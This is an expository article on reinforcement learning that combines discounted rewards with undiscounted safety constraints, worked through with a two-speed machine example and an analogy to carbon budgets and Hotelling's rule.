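# Combining discounted rewards with undiscounted safety constraints in a single agent objective

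## Why an agent may discount its rewards but not its safety limits

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of a numerical signal called the reward. Most work in the field discounts that reward, so that a unit earned later adds less to the total than a unit earned now. Engineers who also want the agent to stay safe often add a separate signal for harm and cap its total. The case for discounting harm is much weaker, because an explosion next year does the same damage as one today. Leaving harm undiscounted gives an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards under a limit that counts harm equally whenever it occurs.

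### Markov decision processes and ways of adding up reward

The standard model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of each state that may follow. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, whatever path led there. Time runs in steps $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$

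A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. It may choose actions at random, but the probabilities for a given state are the same at step 3 and at step 3,000. A time-dependent policy can also depend on the step number.

A run without end produces an endless stream of rewards $r_t$, and there are several ways to turn the stream into one number:

$$\text{total: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} r_t\Big] \qquad \text{discounted: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big] \qquad \text{average: } \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\Big]$$

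The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by $\gamma$, so $\gamma = 1$ means no discounting. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away has about 0.35 times the weight of an immediate one.

The choice of criterion can change which behaviour is best. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the agent picks one of three routes at the start. Over the next five steps, the routes yield 6, 0 and 0, so the first is best. With a discount factor of 0.9, they yield 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. Cutting the discount factor to 0.2 makes the first best again. The third has the highest long-run average, at 11 per step. The survey also notes that the long-run average is unaffected by what happens in any initial stretch of the run, however long.

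### Reasons to discount reward

The simplest reason to discount rewards is that their undiscounted total may be infinite. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, the discounted sum is at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, or ten times $r_{\max}$ when $\gamma = 0.9$. Discounting therefore lets us compare policies that would otherwise both earn an infinite total.

Another reason to discount rewards is impatience. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) connect the discount factor to the economics of time preference, where $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ acts as an interest rate. A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of about 11% per step.

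The discount factor can also represent the chance that the run stops. If an outside event, such as someone switching the robot off or bad weather wrecking the engine, ends the run with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, then the agent receives a reward at step $t$ only if the run lasts that long, which has probability $\gamma^t$. The expected undiscounted sum of rewards up to the random stop therefore equals the discounted sum over an endless run. Dewanto and Gallagher caution that a constant $\gamma$ may misrepresent the stopping time when the chance of stopping depends on what the agent does. This matters for safety because a catastrophe caused by the agent is a stop of this kind.

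Discounting also makes learning more stable. Many algorithms start from a guess at the value of each state and improve it by repeated updates. With a factor below 1, each update multiplies the largest gap between any two sets of guesses by at most that factor, so the updates settle on a single answer. Without discounting, the basic form of this procedure may never converge. Discounting also shortens the future that the agent has to estimate. With a factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, everything after the first 66 steps adds at most 0.01 to the sum. A lower factor can also improve performance when data are scarce. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) studied this effect in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*. They showed that, for several learning methods, lowering the factor is equivalent to adding an explicit regularisation term, the usual remedy for overfitting, to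 the quantity the algorithm minimises.

Discounting can reflect facts about the world or the people the agent serves, such as impatience or the chance of stopping. It can also be used for convenience, to keep sums finite and learning stable, and Dewanto and Gallagher call this kind of discounting artificial.

### Why these reasons fit catastrophes badly

Here, a catastrophe is an irreversible failure that ends the run, after which the agent receives no further reward. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, give the example of a chemical plant that may explode when temperature or pressure passes a threshold. The reward is the plant's yield. They consider it inappropriate to count the explosion as a loss in that same reward, for instance when human lives are at stake.

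If each step is a week and harm is discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, an explosion a year from now counts about 1/240 as much as one today. The owner prefers early yield because it can be invested to earn interest, but that is no reason to treat a late injury as milder than an early one. Discounting also isn't needed to keep the total harm finite when a catastrophe ends the run, because it can happen only once.

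Of the reasons for discounting rewards, the chance of stopping is the most likely to apply to safety limits too. If a plant may close for unrelated reasons, an explosion in the distant future is less likely to occur. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) uses this interpretation. Its discounted safety value is exactly the probability that no violation occurs before a random stop, which comes after each step with a fixed probability. The interpretation is sound, but it concerns a run whose average length is set by the discount factor. At a factor of 0.9, the stop comes after ten steps on average, so the value is a poor guide to the safety of a plant meant to operate for decades.

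### Constrained decision processes and three kinds of limit

A constrained Markov decision process adds a safety cost $c_t$ and a limit on that cost to the ordinary model. The cost is separate from the reward and records harm or rule violations at each step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this approach, in which the agent seeks high reward only among policies whose costs stay within the limit, with adjusting the reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses a definition typical of work with neural networks, which discounts reward and cost by the same factor and considers only stationary policies.

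Giving the two signals their own factors, $\gamma_r$ for reward and $\gamma_c$ for cost, opens up more possibilities. The agent maximises $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma_r^t r_t]$ subject to one of these:

- A lifetime risk limit, $\Pr(\text{a catastrophe ever happens}) \le \delta$. The date of the catastrophe makes no difference.
- A long-run average limit, $\lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\mathbb{E}[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t] \le d$. This suits harm that recurs, such as emissions or minor violations. A single catastrophe divided by an ever longer run comes to nothing.
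- A discounted safety limit, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma_c^t c_t] \le d$ with $\gamma_c$ below 1. Every step counts, with fading weight.

In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) catalogue seven variants, all paired with a discounted reward. The long-run average is not among them. The discounted safety limit is among the most popular, partly because it has the same mathematical structure as the reward. A closely related variant limits discounted visits to a set of unsafe states. The joint chance constraint caps the probability of ever entering such a set, like the lifetime risk limit, but over episodes of fixed length. Wachi and colleagues describe it as hard to solve directly, and most work on it relies on approximations or extra assumptions. Another variant requires the cumulative cost to stay within budget with probability 1, whereas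 a cap on the expected cost would allow some bad runs. The remaining three cap each step separately. They don't add up costs over time, so the question of how to weight later harm hardly arises.

Agents are commonly trained with a mix of discounted and undiscounted sums. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that many benchmark tasks set the cost threshold as an undiscounted sum over an episode, even though the algorithm works with discounted returns. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses separate discount factors for reward and cost, both below 1. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) states that implementations often give cost the higher factor because satisfying the constraint matters most.

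### How a probability becomes a sum of costs

Operations researchers worked with unequal discount factors before reinforcement learning researchers did. In *Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards* (1995), Feinberg and Shwartz let the objective and the constraints have different discount factors, with production and systems with several time scales in mind. Their later *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gave an algorithm for minimising one discounted cost under a limit on another, provided both factors are strictly below 1.

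In *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, Geibel (2001) discounted the value of a policy but not its risk, which he defined as the probability of entering a fatal state. He looked for the best policy whose risk stays below a threshold chosen by the user. Most researchers of the time took "risk" to mean the variability of the return. Geibel and Wysotzki later found that a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goal as fast as possible, so variance can miss the danger entirely.

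A probability of disaster does not look like a sum of costs, which is what a constrained decision process needs. Geibel and Wysotzki close the gap with a small construction. Let $\Phi$ be the set of error states, all of which end the run. The risk of policy $\pi$ from state $x$ is

$$\rho^\pi(x) = \Pr(\text{the run enters } \Phi \mid x_0 = x).$$

Now add one extra state, $\eta$, where nothing further happens. Whenever a run ends, whether harmlessly or in an error state, the agent moves to $\eta$ and stays there. The move from an error state to $\eta$ carries a cost of 1, and every other move carries a cost of 0. Along any single run the costs therefore sum to 1 if the run hit an error state and to 0 if it did not. The expected value of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so

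$$\rho^\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma_c^t c_t\Big] \quad\text{with } \gamma_c = 1.$$

The discount factor for the safety constraint, $\gamma_c$, has to be exactly 1. If it is smaller, a run that enters an error state at step $n$ adds only $\gamma_c^n$ to the sum, so the sum understates the risk, especially for late failures.

The safety cost must also be incurred only once per run. If a run continues after entering an unsafe state, the sum counts visits. Suppose that 1% of runs enter an unsafe state and stay there for 20 steps. The risk is 0.01 but the expected count is 0.2, so a cap of 0.05 on the count would reject a policy that is well within a 5% risk limit. This error is on the cautious side because the probability of any visit never exceeds the expected number of visits, and Wachi and colleagues therefore class the undiscounted count as a conservative approximation.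 Discounting makes the count less conservative. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a constraint of this type over a run of $T$ steps with permitted risk $\delta$. The guarantee holds exactly when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1, but below 1 the true risk can exceed $\delta$ by an amount of order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$. Tightening the threshold restores the guarantee but makes the constraint more conservative.

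### The price of safety cost

The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to put a price on the constraint. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected discounted reward of a policy, $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected sum of safety costs and $d$ for the limit. The problem in its standard form, as in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; \big[\,J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\,\big].$$

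The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward subtracted from the score for each unit of safety cost. It rises while the policy's safety cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it. If the best policy would respect the limit even without this penalty, $\lambda$ is zero.

When reward and cost share a discount factor, the two streams merge into a single reward, $r_t - \lambda c_t$, and the inner problem becomes an ordinary one. Wachi and colleagues give this as one reason for the popularity of the discounted form. With unequal factors the streams no longer merge. Viewed from the start of the run, a unit of reward at step $t$ weighs $\gamma_r^t$ and a unit of safety cost at the same step weighs $\lambda\gamma_c^t$. The exchange rate between reward and safety, meaning how much current reward the agent will give up to avoid one unit of current safety cost, is then

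$$\lambda \left(\frac{\gamma_c}{\gamma_r}\right)^{t}.$$

If rewards and safety costs have equal discount factors, the weight on costs relative to rewards stays at $\lambda$ at every step. With a reward discount factor of $\gamma_r = 0.9$ and a cost discount factor of $\gamma_c = 1$, this weight grows by about 11% a step, so it doubles in roughly seven steps and is ten times as large by step 22.

Even the correct Lagrange multiplier does not always identify the right policy. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* illustrates this with one state and two actions. The first action gives one unit less reward than the second, but the constraint requires choosing the first at least half the time. The correct multiplier is 1, which gives both actions the same combined score. Never taking the first action then scores as well as taking it half the time, although it violates the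 constraint. The best permitted policy has to randomise, and only the constraint determines the probabilities.

### When a stationary policy is enough

When rewards and costs share one discount factor below 1, a stationary policy can do as well as any other. The argument in the same post uses discounted frequencies, which measure how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits counting less. These frequencies determine every discounted sum of rewards or costs. For any policy, one can build a stationary policy with the same frequencies by setting the probability of each action in a state to that action's share of the state's discounted visits. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a problem with $M$ constraints has an optimal stationary policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a non-random one. In a finite problem with a single limit, such a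 policy randomizes in at most one state.

The argument depends on having one set of frequencies, but two discount factors produce two sets, and a stationary policy that matches one generally won't match the other. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore search beyond memoryless policies. For two unequal factors below 1, Geibel and Wysotzki cite a theorem by Feinberg and Shwartz that some optimal policy is eventually stationary, meaning it may change with time up to a certain step but follows a fixed rule from then on.

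A constraint on a probability can cause a worse problem by leaving the agent with no optimal policy. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) gives an example that combines a discounted objective with a constraint on the probability of reaching certain states. The agent must take a costly action to satisfy the constraint. It can bring its expected cost as close to zero as it likes by lowering the probability of taking that action, but the cost reaches zero only if the agent never takes it, which violates the constraint.

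### The two-speed machine

The comparison from here on uses a toy problem. A machine is either running or broken. At each step while it runs, the agent chooses a slow or fast speed. The slow speed gives a reward of 0.5 and carries no risk. The fast speed gives a reward of 1, after which the machine has a 1% chance of breaking. A broken machine stays broken and gives no reward.

The reward discount factor is 0.9. At the start, the probability that the machine ever breaks must be at most 0.05. In Geibel's terms, a breakdown has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and the expected undiscounted sum of costs must be at most 0.05.

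The agent stays within the limit if it always runs Slow, but then it uses none of its allowance. Always running Fast eventually breaks the machine with probability 1. The limit permits some Fast steps, and the agent has to decide when to take them.

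## A limit on lifetime risk: why the agent takes its risks early

The two-speed machine's 5% limit on lifetime risk allows about five Fast steps, which the agent can take at any point in an endless run. A Fast step carries the same 1% chance of a breakdown whenever the agent takes it, but its extra reward is discounted by 10% for each step of delay. The agent therefore does best by running the machine Fast from the start, reaching the risk limit within six steps, and running it Slow from then on.

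### How the price of safety rises

A lifetime risk limit does not discount safety costs, so step $t$ adds $\gamma^t(r_t-\lambda\gamma^{-t}c_t)$ to the score the agent maximises, where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. One unit of safety cost at step $t$ therefore cancels $\lambda\gamma^{-t}$ units of reward at that step.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward needed to justify a given risk of breakdown is 2.9 times its starting level after 10 steps and 194 times after 50. With a factor of 0.99, it rises by 1% a step and is 1.65 times its starting level after 50 steps. The required reward rises because later rewards count for less from the start of the run, while a breakdown does the same damage at any step.

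The same figures determine when the agent should save its allowance for a better opportunity. At a factor of 0.9, waiting ten steps is justified only if the later risk brings at least 2.9 times as much reward per unit of risk as one taken today. For a wait of 50 steps, it has to bring 194 times as much. An impatient agent will therefore use its allowance on small gains today, even if it foresees far larger gains later.

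### The best plan for the two-speed machine

The machine survives five Fast steps with probability $0.99^5 \approx 0.951$, which is a risk of 4.90%. A sixth would bring the risk to 5.85%, above the limit. The agent can use what remains of the allowance by running Fast on the sixth step with some probability $p$, chosen so that

$$0.99^5\,(1-0.01\,p)=0.95, \qquad p\approx 0.104.$$

After that it runs Slow forever.

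At step $t$ of the Fast stretch, the machine is still running with probability $0.99^t$ and reward has weight $0.9^t$, so the first five steps contribute $\sum_{t=0}^{4}0.891^t\approx 4.02$. The sixth step has a combined weight of $0.891^5\approx 0.562$. Running Slow forever from there is worth 5, and the small chance of one more Fast step adds about 0.047. The plan's total value is therefore $4.02+0.562\times 5.047\approx 6.86$.

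| Plan | Lifetime risk | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always Slow | 0% | 5.00 |
| One draw at the start: always Fast with probability 0.05, otherwise always Slow | 5% | 5.21 |
| Slow for 10 steps, then as many Fast steps as the limit allows, then Slow | 5% | 5.65 |
| Fast for 5 steps, Fast with probability 0.104 on the sixth, then Slow | 5% | 6.86 |
| Always Fast | 100% | 9.17 |

The middle three plans are equally safe by the standard of the lifetime limit. Only the discounted reward separates them.

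Swapping two neighbouring steps shows why early Fast steps are better. Let $s$ be the Slow reward, $g$ the extra reward from Fast and $h$ the chance that a Fast step breaks the machine. Running Fast and then Slow is worth $s+g+\gamma(1-h)s$ over the two steps, while running Slow and then Fast is worth $s+\gamma(s+g)$. Either order leaves the machine working with probability $1-h$, so whatever follows is worth the same. Subtracting the second value from the first shows that Fast should come first when

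$$(1-\gamma)\,g \;>\; \gamma\,h\,s.$$

The left side, 0.05, is the benefit of getting the extra reward one step sooner. The right side, 0.0045, is the Slow reward the agent expects to lose because the machine may break one step sooner. The benefit is larger here, so the agent takes every Fast step as early as it can.

The same inequality determines both when the agent should run Fast and whether it should run Fast at all. If the inequality fails, the agent should never run Fast. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ then gives $g \le \gamma h\,s/(1-\gamma)$, where $s/(1-\gamma)$ is the value of running Slow forever. The extra reward from a single Fast step is therefore no greater than the future Slow reward the agent expects to lose by taking it, so even an agent with no safety limit would run Slow.

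For this machine, the switch comes at a discount factor of about 0.990. An agent with a factor of 0.995 uses none of its risk allowance, because it values the machine's later output enough to protect the machine anyway. Heavier discounting makes the risk more attractive and also leads the agent to take it earlier.

The multiplier gives another way to find the switch from Fast to Slow. One Fast step followed by Slow forever gains $0.5-0.9\times0.01\times5=0.455$ over staying with Slow, at a risk of 0.01, which is 45.5 units of reward per unit of risk. Since the agent randomises on the sixth step, it must be indifferent between Fast and Slow there, so $\lambda\gamma^{-5}=45.5$ and $\lambda\approx26.9$. The reward needed to justify a unit of risk is therefore 26.9 at the start, 41.0 on the fifth step, 45.5 on the sixth and 50.6 on the seventh. Fast's 45.5 exceeds this requirement for the first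 five steps and falls short from the seventh on. Allowing for the other Fast steps in the plan changes the early figures slightly but none of the choices. The multiplier also implies that tightening the limit from 5% to 4.9% would lose about 0.027 of reward.

The plan works only if the agent keeps track of how much risk it has already taken, since an agent that started a fresh 5% allowance at every step would run Fast forever. The agent also needs a correct estimate of the hazard. If the true chance of a breakdown were 2% per Fast step, the same plan would carry a lifetime risk of 9.8%. Five steps are too few to reveal the mistake, because the machine would survive them about 90% of the time, compared with 95% if the estimate were right. By the time the agent had gathered more evidence, it would already have taken all the risk. The basic model leaves out this practical objection to taking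 risks early because it assumes that the agent knows every probability from the start.

### Why no stationary policy comes close

A stationary policy must choose Fast with the same probability $p$ at every step while the machine runs. If $p$ is above zero, the machine survives $n$ steps with probability $(1-0.01p)^n$, which falls to zero as $n$ grows. Even with $p = 0.001$, the machine is certain to break down eventually, after 100,000 steps on average. The only stationary policy within the limit is therefore to always choose Slow, which is worth 5, or 27% less than the best plan.

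This failure does not depend on discounting. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum et al., 2026) studies agents that try to reach a goal while keeping the probability of ever entering a forbidden state below a limit. Neither the probability of reaching the goal nor the probability of entering a forbidden state is discounted. The paper's example has a starting state, a goal and a forbidden state, and the agent cannot leave the last two. In the starting state, the agent can wait or try. Trying leaves it there 90% of the time. Otherwise it moves to the forbidden state with probability $\beta$ and to the goal with probability $1-\beta$.

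With $\beta=0.1$ and a 9% limit on the risk of the forbidden state, any stationary policy that tries with positive probability breaks the limit, because it keeps trying until it leaves the start and so ends in the forbidden state 10% of the time. The only permitted stationary policy never tries and never reaches the goal. If the agent instead chooses at random once, at the beginning, between always trying (probability 0.9) and always waiting (probability 0.1), its risk is exactly 9% and it reaches the goal with probability 0.81. In general, when the limit is $\beta(1-\beta)$, such a random choice gives the agent probability $(1-\beta)^2$ of reaching the goal, so its advantage over every permitted stationary policy approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0.

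The agent has to remember the result of the lottery, so its behaviour depends on its past. Omidi and colleagues note that a policy depending only on the current state and the step number can achieve the same probabilities. In the example, such a policy becomes less likely to try as time goes on, because under the lottery, an agent still at the start after many steps probably drew "wait".

For the two-speed machine, a lottery between always running Fast and always running Slow meets the limit but is worth only 5.21. Omidi and colleagues prove that lotteries are optimal in their problem, where it makes no difference when the agent reaches the goal. Timing matters here because the reward is discounted. A machine that the lottery assigns to Fast keeps running Fast long after the extra reward has been discounted to almost nothing, and it is certain to break eventually. The best plan runs every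 machine Fast for a short time at the start, when the extra reward is worth most.

When the discount factors differ, restricting the search to stationary policies can sacrifice a lot of reward, and it is usually done to make computation easier. Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, searched among stationary policies without randomisation because this gave them a workable algorithm for problems with several discount factors. Their method would not help on the two-speed machine under a lifetime limit, because it could only return the policy of always choosing Slow.

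### What Feinberg and Shwartz proved

Feinberg and Shwartz worked out the general theory of unequal discount factors in the 1990s. Their 1994 paper, *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*, concerns an agent without constraints that maximises a sum of several discounted rewards, each with its own factor. It shows that for some problems with finitely many states and actions, every stationary policy, randomised or not, falls short of the best achievable value by at least some fixed amount. An optimal policy still exists, and it is eventually stationary and needs no randomisation.

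Their 1995 paper, *Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards*, added constraints. If at least one policy satisfies the constraints, some optimal policy is eventually stationary. It randomises only before it becomes stationary, and randomising adds at most as many extra actions as there are constraints. The best plan for the two-speed machine has the same form. With one constraint, the agent randomises on one step, and it follows a fixed rule from the seventh step on.

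This limit on randomisation was new even for problems with a single discount factor. A stationary policy that randomises in one state must randomise again every time it returns to that state, perhaps infinitely often, whereas the policies of Feinberg and Shwartz stop randomising after a limited number of points.

One way to analyse such problems is to add the elapsed time to the state, a form of state augmentation. Feinberg and Shwartz use it in *Mixed Criteria* to turn a problem with several discount factors into an ordinary one with a single factor. The new problem has infinitely many states, since the step number has no upper limit. The solution still has a finite description because it is eventually stationary, so the agent needs only a table of decisions for the early steps and one fixed rule for the rest.

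The proof that an optimal policy settles down depends on the criterion that fades most slowly. Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, outlines it for a weighted sum of rewards. Call the slowest-fading factor $\beta_1$ and the next $\beta_2$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest loss that a single wrong action can cause under the first criterion, and let $D$ be the largest difference that any choice of policy can make under the second. With two criteria, a wrong action under the first can't be worthwhile from step $n$ on if

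$$\varepsilon \;>\; \left(\frac{\beta_2}{\beta_1}\right)^{n} D.$$

Since $\beta_2/\beta_1$ is below 1, the right side shrinks towards zero, so the inequality holds from some step on. After that, the agent chooses only among actions optimal under the first criterion and uses the second to break ties.

The same comparison limits how long the agent can keep running the two-speed machine on Fast. Safety is the slow-fading criterion, with a factor of 1, and reward has a factor of 0.9. An unnecessary Fast step carries a safety penalty of $\varepsilon=26.9\times0.01\approx0.269$. The choice of policy can change the discounted reward by at most the difference between always Fast and always Slow, so $D\approx4.17$. The inequality first holds at $n=27$, so the agent must have stopped running Fast by then, though it actually stops much sooner.

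Carmon also explains that the theorem requires a finite problem because, with infinitely many actions, the smallest loss $\varepsilon$ can be zero. For example, a machine might have a continuous speed dial and a hazard that grows with the square of the extra speed. The last bit of extra speed then adds almost no risk. Under the best plan, the agent turns the dial down by roughly a tenth at each late step and never quite reaches Slow.

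### A cost factor of exactly 1

The theorems assume that every discount factor is strictly below 1, and so does the algorithm in *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors*. A lifetime risk limit uses a discount factor of exactly 1 for costs. The sum of costs stays finite, but it is less obvious that an optimal policy exists.

An optimal policy exists if the problem is finite and some policy meets the limit. The probability of a catastrophe within the first $n$ steps depends only on the first $n$ decisions, so a small change in those decisions changes it only slightly. The lifetime limit holds exactly when this probability is at most $\delta$ for every $n$. Consider a sequence of policies that all meet the limit and whose discounted rewards approach the highest achievable under it. A subsequence converges to a single policy, which also keeps the probability at most $\delta$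 for every $n$ and achieves that highest reward.

The argument fails when the agent has to reach something instead of avoiding it. Policies that reach a target later and later can approach a policy that never reaches it, which is why the example from *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* has no optimal policy. The paper also proves that near-optimal stationary policies always exist when the agent has to reach the target with the highest possible probability. One such policy modifies the policy with the lowest discounted cost by adding a tiny probability of every other action that keeps the target within reach. The same change would make the two-speed machine certain to break down, because it would add a tiny constant probability of running Fast.

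The rest of the structure also holds under a lifetime risk limit. Once the comparison of $\varepsilon$ and $D$ has ruled out all unnecessary risk, the agent chooses among the safest actions by discounted reward alone, and a stationary rule is enough. That leaves only finitely many earlier decisions, and because there is one constraint on them, at most one of them needs to be randomised.

### Other ways of discounting the reward

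Later rewards can be discounted without using a constant factor. Researchers who model human choices often prefer hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight of a reward falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Carmon and Shwartz (2008), in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, asked which weights still lead to eventually stationary policies. Their theorem covers weights that can be written as a finite or infinite sum of ordinary discount terms, $f(n)=\sum_k c_k\beta_k^n$, as long as the sum converges absolutely from some step on. Some of these weights have a discount rate that falls with time, as in models of human choice. Hyperbolic weights are not covered because they eventually shrink more slowly than the powers of any constant factor below 1.

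Carmon and Shwartz also give an example in which the optimal policy never stops switching between actions. The agent repeatedly chooses between a two-step loop with a reward of 3 and a four-step loop with a reward of 4. The weight at step $n$ is $0.45^n$, doubled at every sixth step, but it still falls at every step. The best policy alternates forever, taking the long loop from each doubled step and then the short loop. Its total weighted reward is 8.19, compared with 8.17 for always taking the long loop and 6.79 for always taking the short one.

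Under a lifetime risk limit, if reward has weight $f(t)$, the weight on safety relative to reward is $\lambda/f(t)$. With hyperbolic weights $f(t)=(1+0.1t)^{-2}$, this ratio is 4 times its starting level after 10 steps and 36 times after 50. It grows faster at first than it would with a constant discount factor of 0.9, but later it is far lower. If the weights have a finite sum and the problem is finite, the remaining reward eventually becomes too small to justify any avoidable risk, so the agent must stop taking such risks after a finite number of steps, whatever the exact form of discounting. It need not settle on one safe routine, though, since both loops in the example could be perfectly safe.

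The quantity that fades faster can sometimes determine the agent's late behaviour. Carmon found an example in which an agent can stay in a low state and earn 6 per step, or move up, earn nothing for one step and then earn 8 per step. The weight on these rewards is the average of $0.75^n$ and $0.25^n$. The two options are exactly equal under the $0.75^n$ part, so the $0.25^n$ part makes staying better. Adding a second reward of 100 per step in the upper state, with weight $0.25^n$, permanently reverses the choice, even though this weight is never larger than the first. A slowly fading safety cost therefore determines long-run behaviour only if the difference in safety between two actions does not fade away.

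### When some risk is unavoidable

Everything so far assumes that the agent can stop taking risks by choosing the Slow speed, which is perfectly safe. Real machines always carry some risk. Suppose the two-speed machine also has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking at every step, whatever the agent does. It survives $n$ steps with probability at most $(1-10^{-6})^n$, which falls below 0.95 after about 51,300 steps, or just over 14 hours at one decision per second. Over an endless run the machine breaks with probability 1, so no policy can meet any lifetime limit below 100%.

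Every policy exceeds the limit, so the Lagrange multiplier would rise forever without the constraint ever being met. Capping the difference between the agent's lifetime risk and the lowest possible lifetime risk doesn't help either. Both are 100%, so the difference is always zero and running Fast forever would satisfy the cap.

A common response is to limit the risk over a finite period of $T$ steps. With $T=10{,}000$, the background hazard takes up about 1 percentage point of the 5% allowance. The remainder allows about 4.1 Fast steps instead of 5.1, and the agent again takes them at the start.

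The finite period makes the limit feasible but ignores everything after step $T$. From then on, breakdowns no longer count against the limit, so the best plan takes a second burst of risk, running Fast until the machine breaks. A longer period postpones this burst but leaves less of the allowance for useful risks. With a background hazard of one in a million per step and a 5% limit, the period can't exceed about 51,300 steps. A finite period is reasonable if the machine will really be retired at step $T$, but it is a poor substitute for a lifetime limit if people intend to keep using the machine.

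Another option is to count only avoidable risk. Each Fast step taken by a working machine would add 0.01 to the safety cost, the background hazard would add nothing, and the undiscounted total would have to stay below 0.05 on average. The agent can meet this limit over an endless run, and the limit still makes it stop running Fast. But the limit no longer caps the probability of a catastrophe, and someone has to decide which risks are avoidable.

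Discounting the risk would also make the total finite in a problem like this. Geibel and Wysotzki suggest discounting it for a different reason, to keep their learning algorithm from oscillating, and they propose checking the result against the undiscounted risk.

### The same arithmetic in a carbon budget

Climate economists study a very similar problem. A carbon budget caps the total carbon dioxide the world may emit over a long period, and a tonne counts the same in 2030 as in 2090. But economic models usually discount the costs of cutting emissions. A planner who minimises discounted costs under such a budget has a discounted objective and an undiscounted limit, like the agent.

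Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues (2019), in *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions*, derived the price that leads to the cheapest plan. With a discount rate $r$, the carbon price at time $t$ is

$$p(t)=p_0e^{rt}.$$

The reasoning is the same as for the exchange rate between reward and safety. Avoiding one tonne frees the same amount of the budget at any date. If avoiding the last tonne cost less in discounted terms at one date than at another, the planner could save money by moving some of the effort to the cheaper date. The discounted price $e^{-rt}p(t)$ is therefore constant in the best plan, so $p(t)=p_0e^{rt}$. Setting $\gamma=e^{-r}$ turns this into $\lambda\gamma^{-t}$, with $p_0$ in place of $\lambda$.

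Economists call this Hotelling's rule, after Harold Hotelling's 1931 analysis of exhaustible resources. An owner who sells a barrel of oil today can invest the money, so keeping the barrel makes sense only if the owner expects its price to rise as fast as the investment. *On Differentiated Carbon Prices and Discount Rates* applies the argument to countries with different discount rates. Their carbon prices should grow at different rates, so they cannot always be equal. Agents with different discount factors that shared one risk allowance would face the same problem, and the least patient would want to take its risks first.

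Emmerling and colleagues measured the effect of the discount rate with WITCH, a detailed model of the world economy and energy system. They combined seven carbon budgets, eight discount rates from 1% to 8% and three assumptions about technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The following results are for a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes with all the removal technologies available:

| | 5% discount rate | 2% discount rate |
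|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2020, per tonne | $21 | $55 |
| Carbon price in 2100, per tonne | $1,093 | $289 |
| Year of net-zero emissions | 2072 | 2079 |
| Overshoot, as a share of the budget | 46% | 16% |

The prices grow at close to 5% and 2% a year, as Hotelling's rule predicts. Overshoot here means the net removal of carbon dioxide late in the century, after the world has emitted more than the budget allows. A higher discount rate makes early emission cuts look more expensive relative to later removal, so the planner emits more at first and removes more later. Net-zero emissions also come earlier at the higher rate because the removals have to begin sooner.

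The climate case differs from the machine because later removals can bring total emissions back down, whereas nothing the agent does later can lower the probability that the machine has already broken. The agent can use its risk allowance early, but it can't exceed the allowance and make up the difference later. In the climate results, each percentage point added to the discount rate raises overshoot by about 12 percentage points when both removal technologies are available, and by less than 2 when neither is.

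The discount rate also determines how the cost is divided between generations. Emmerling and colleagues find that at 5%, the policy costs the later generation four times as much as the present one, as a share of economic output. At 2–3%, the burden is about equal. They therefore recommend rates below the 5–6% customary in such models, which is based on market interest rates. The budget doesn't protect later generations from this shift, because it fixes only the total.

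A budget for the whole century also ignores any damage done while emissions exceed it. Some climate researchers have proposed applying the budget only until the world reaches net zero, so that later removals can't make up for an earlier excess. In *The role of negative carbon emissions in reaching the Paris climate targets*, Johansson, Azar and colleagues examined how a target's formulation affects the results of climate-economic models. They note that almost all emission pathways that meet the Paris temperature targets involve net-negative emissions.

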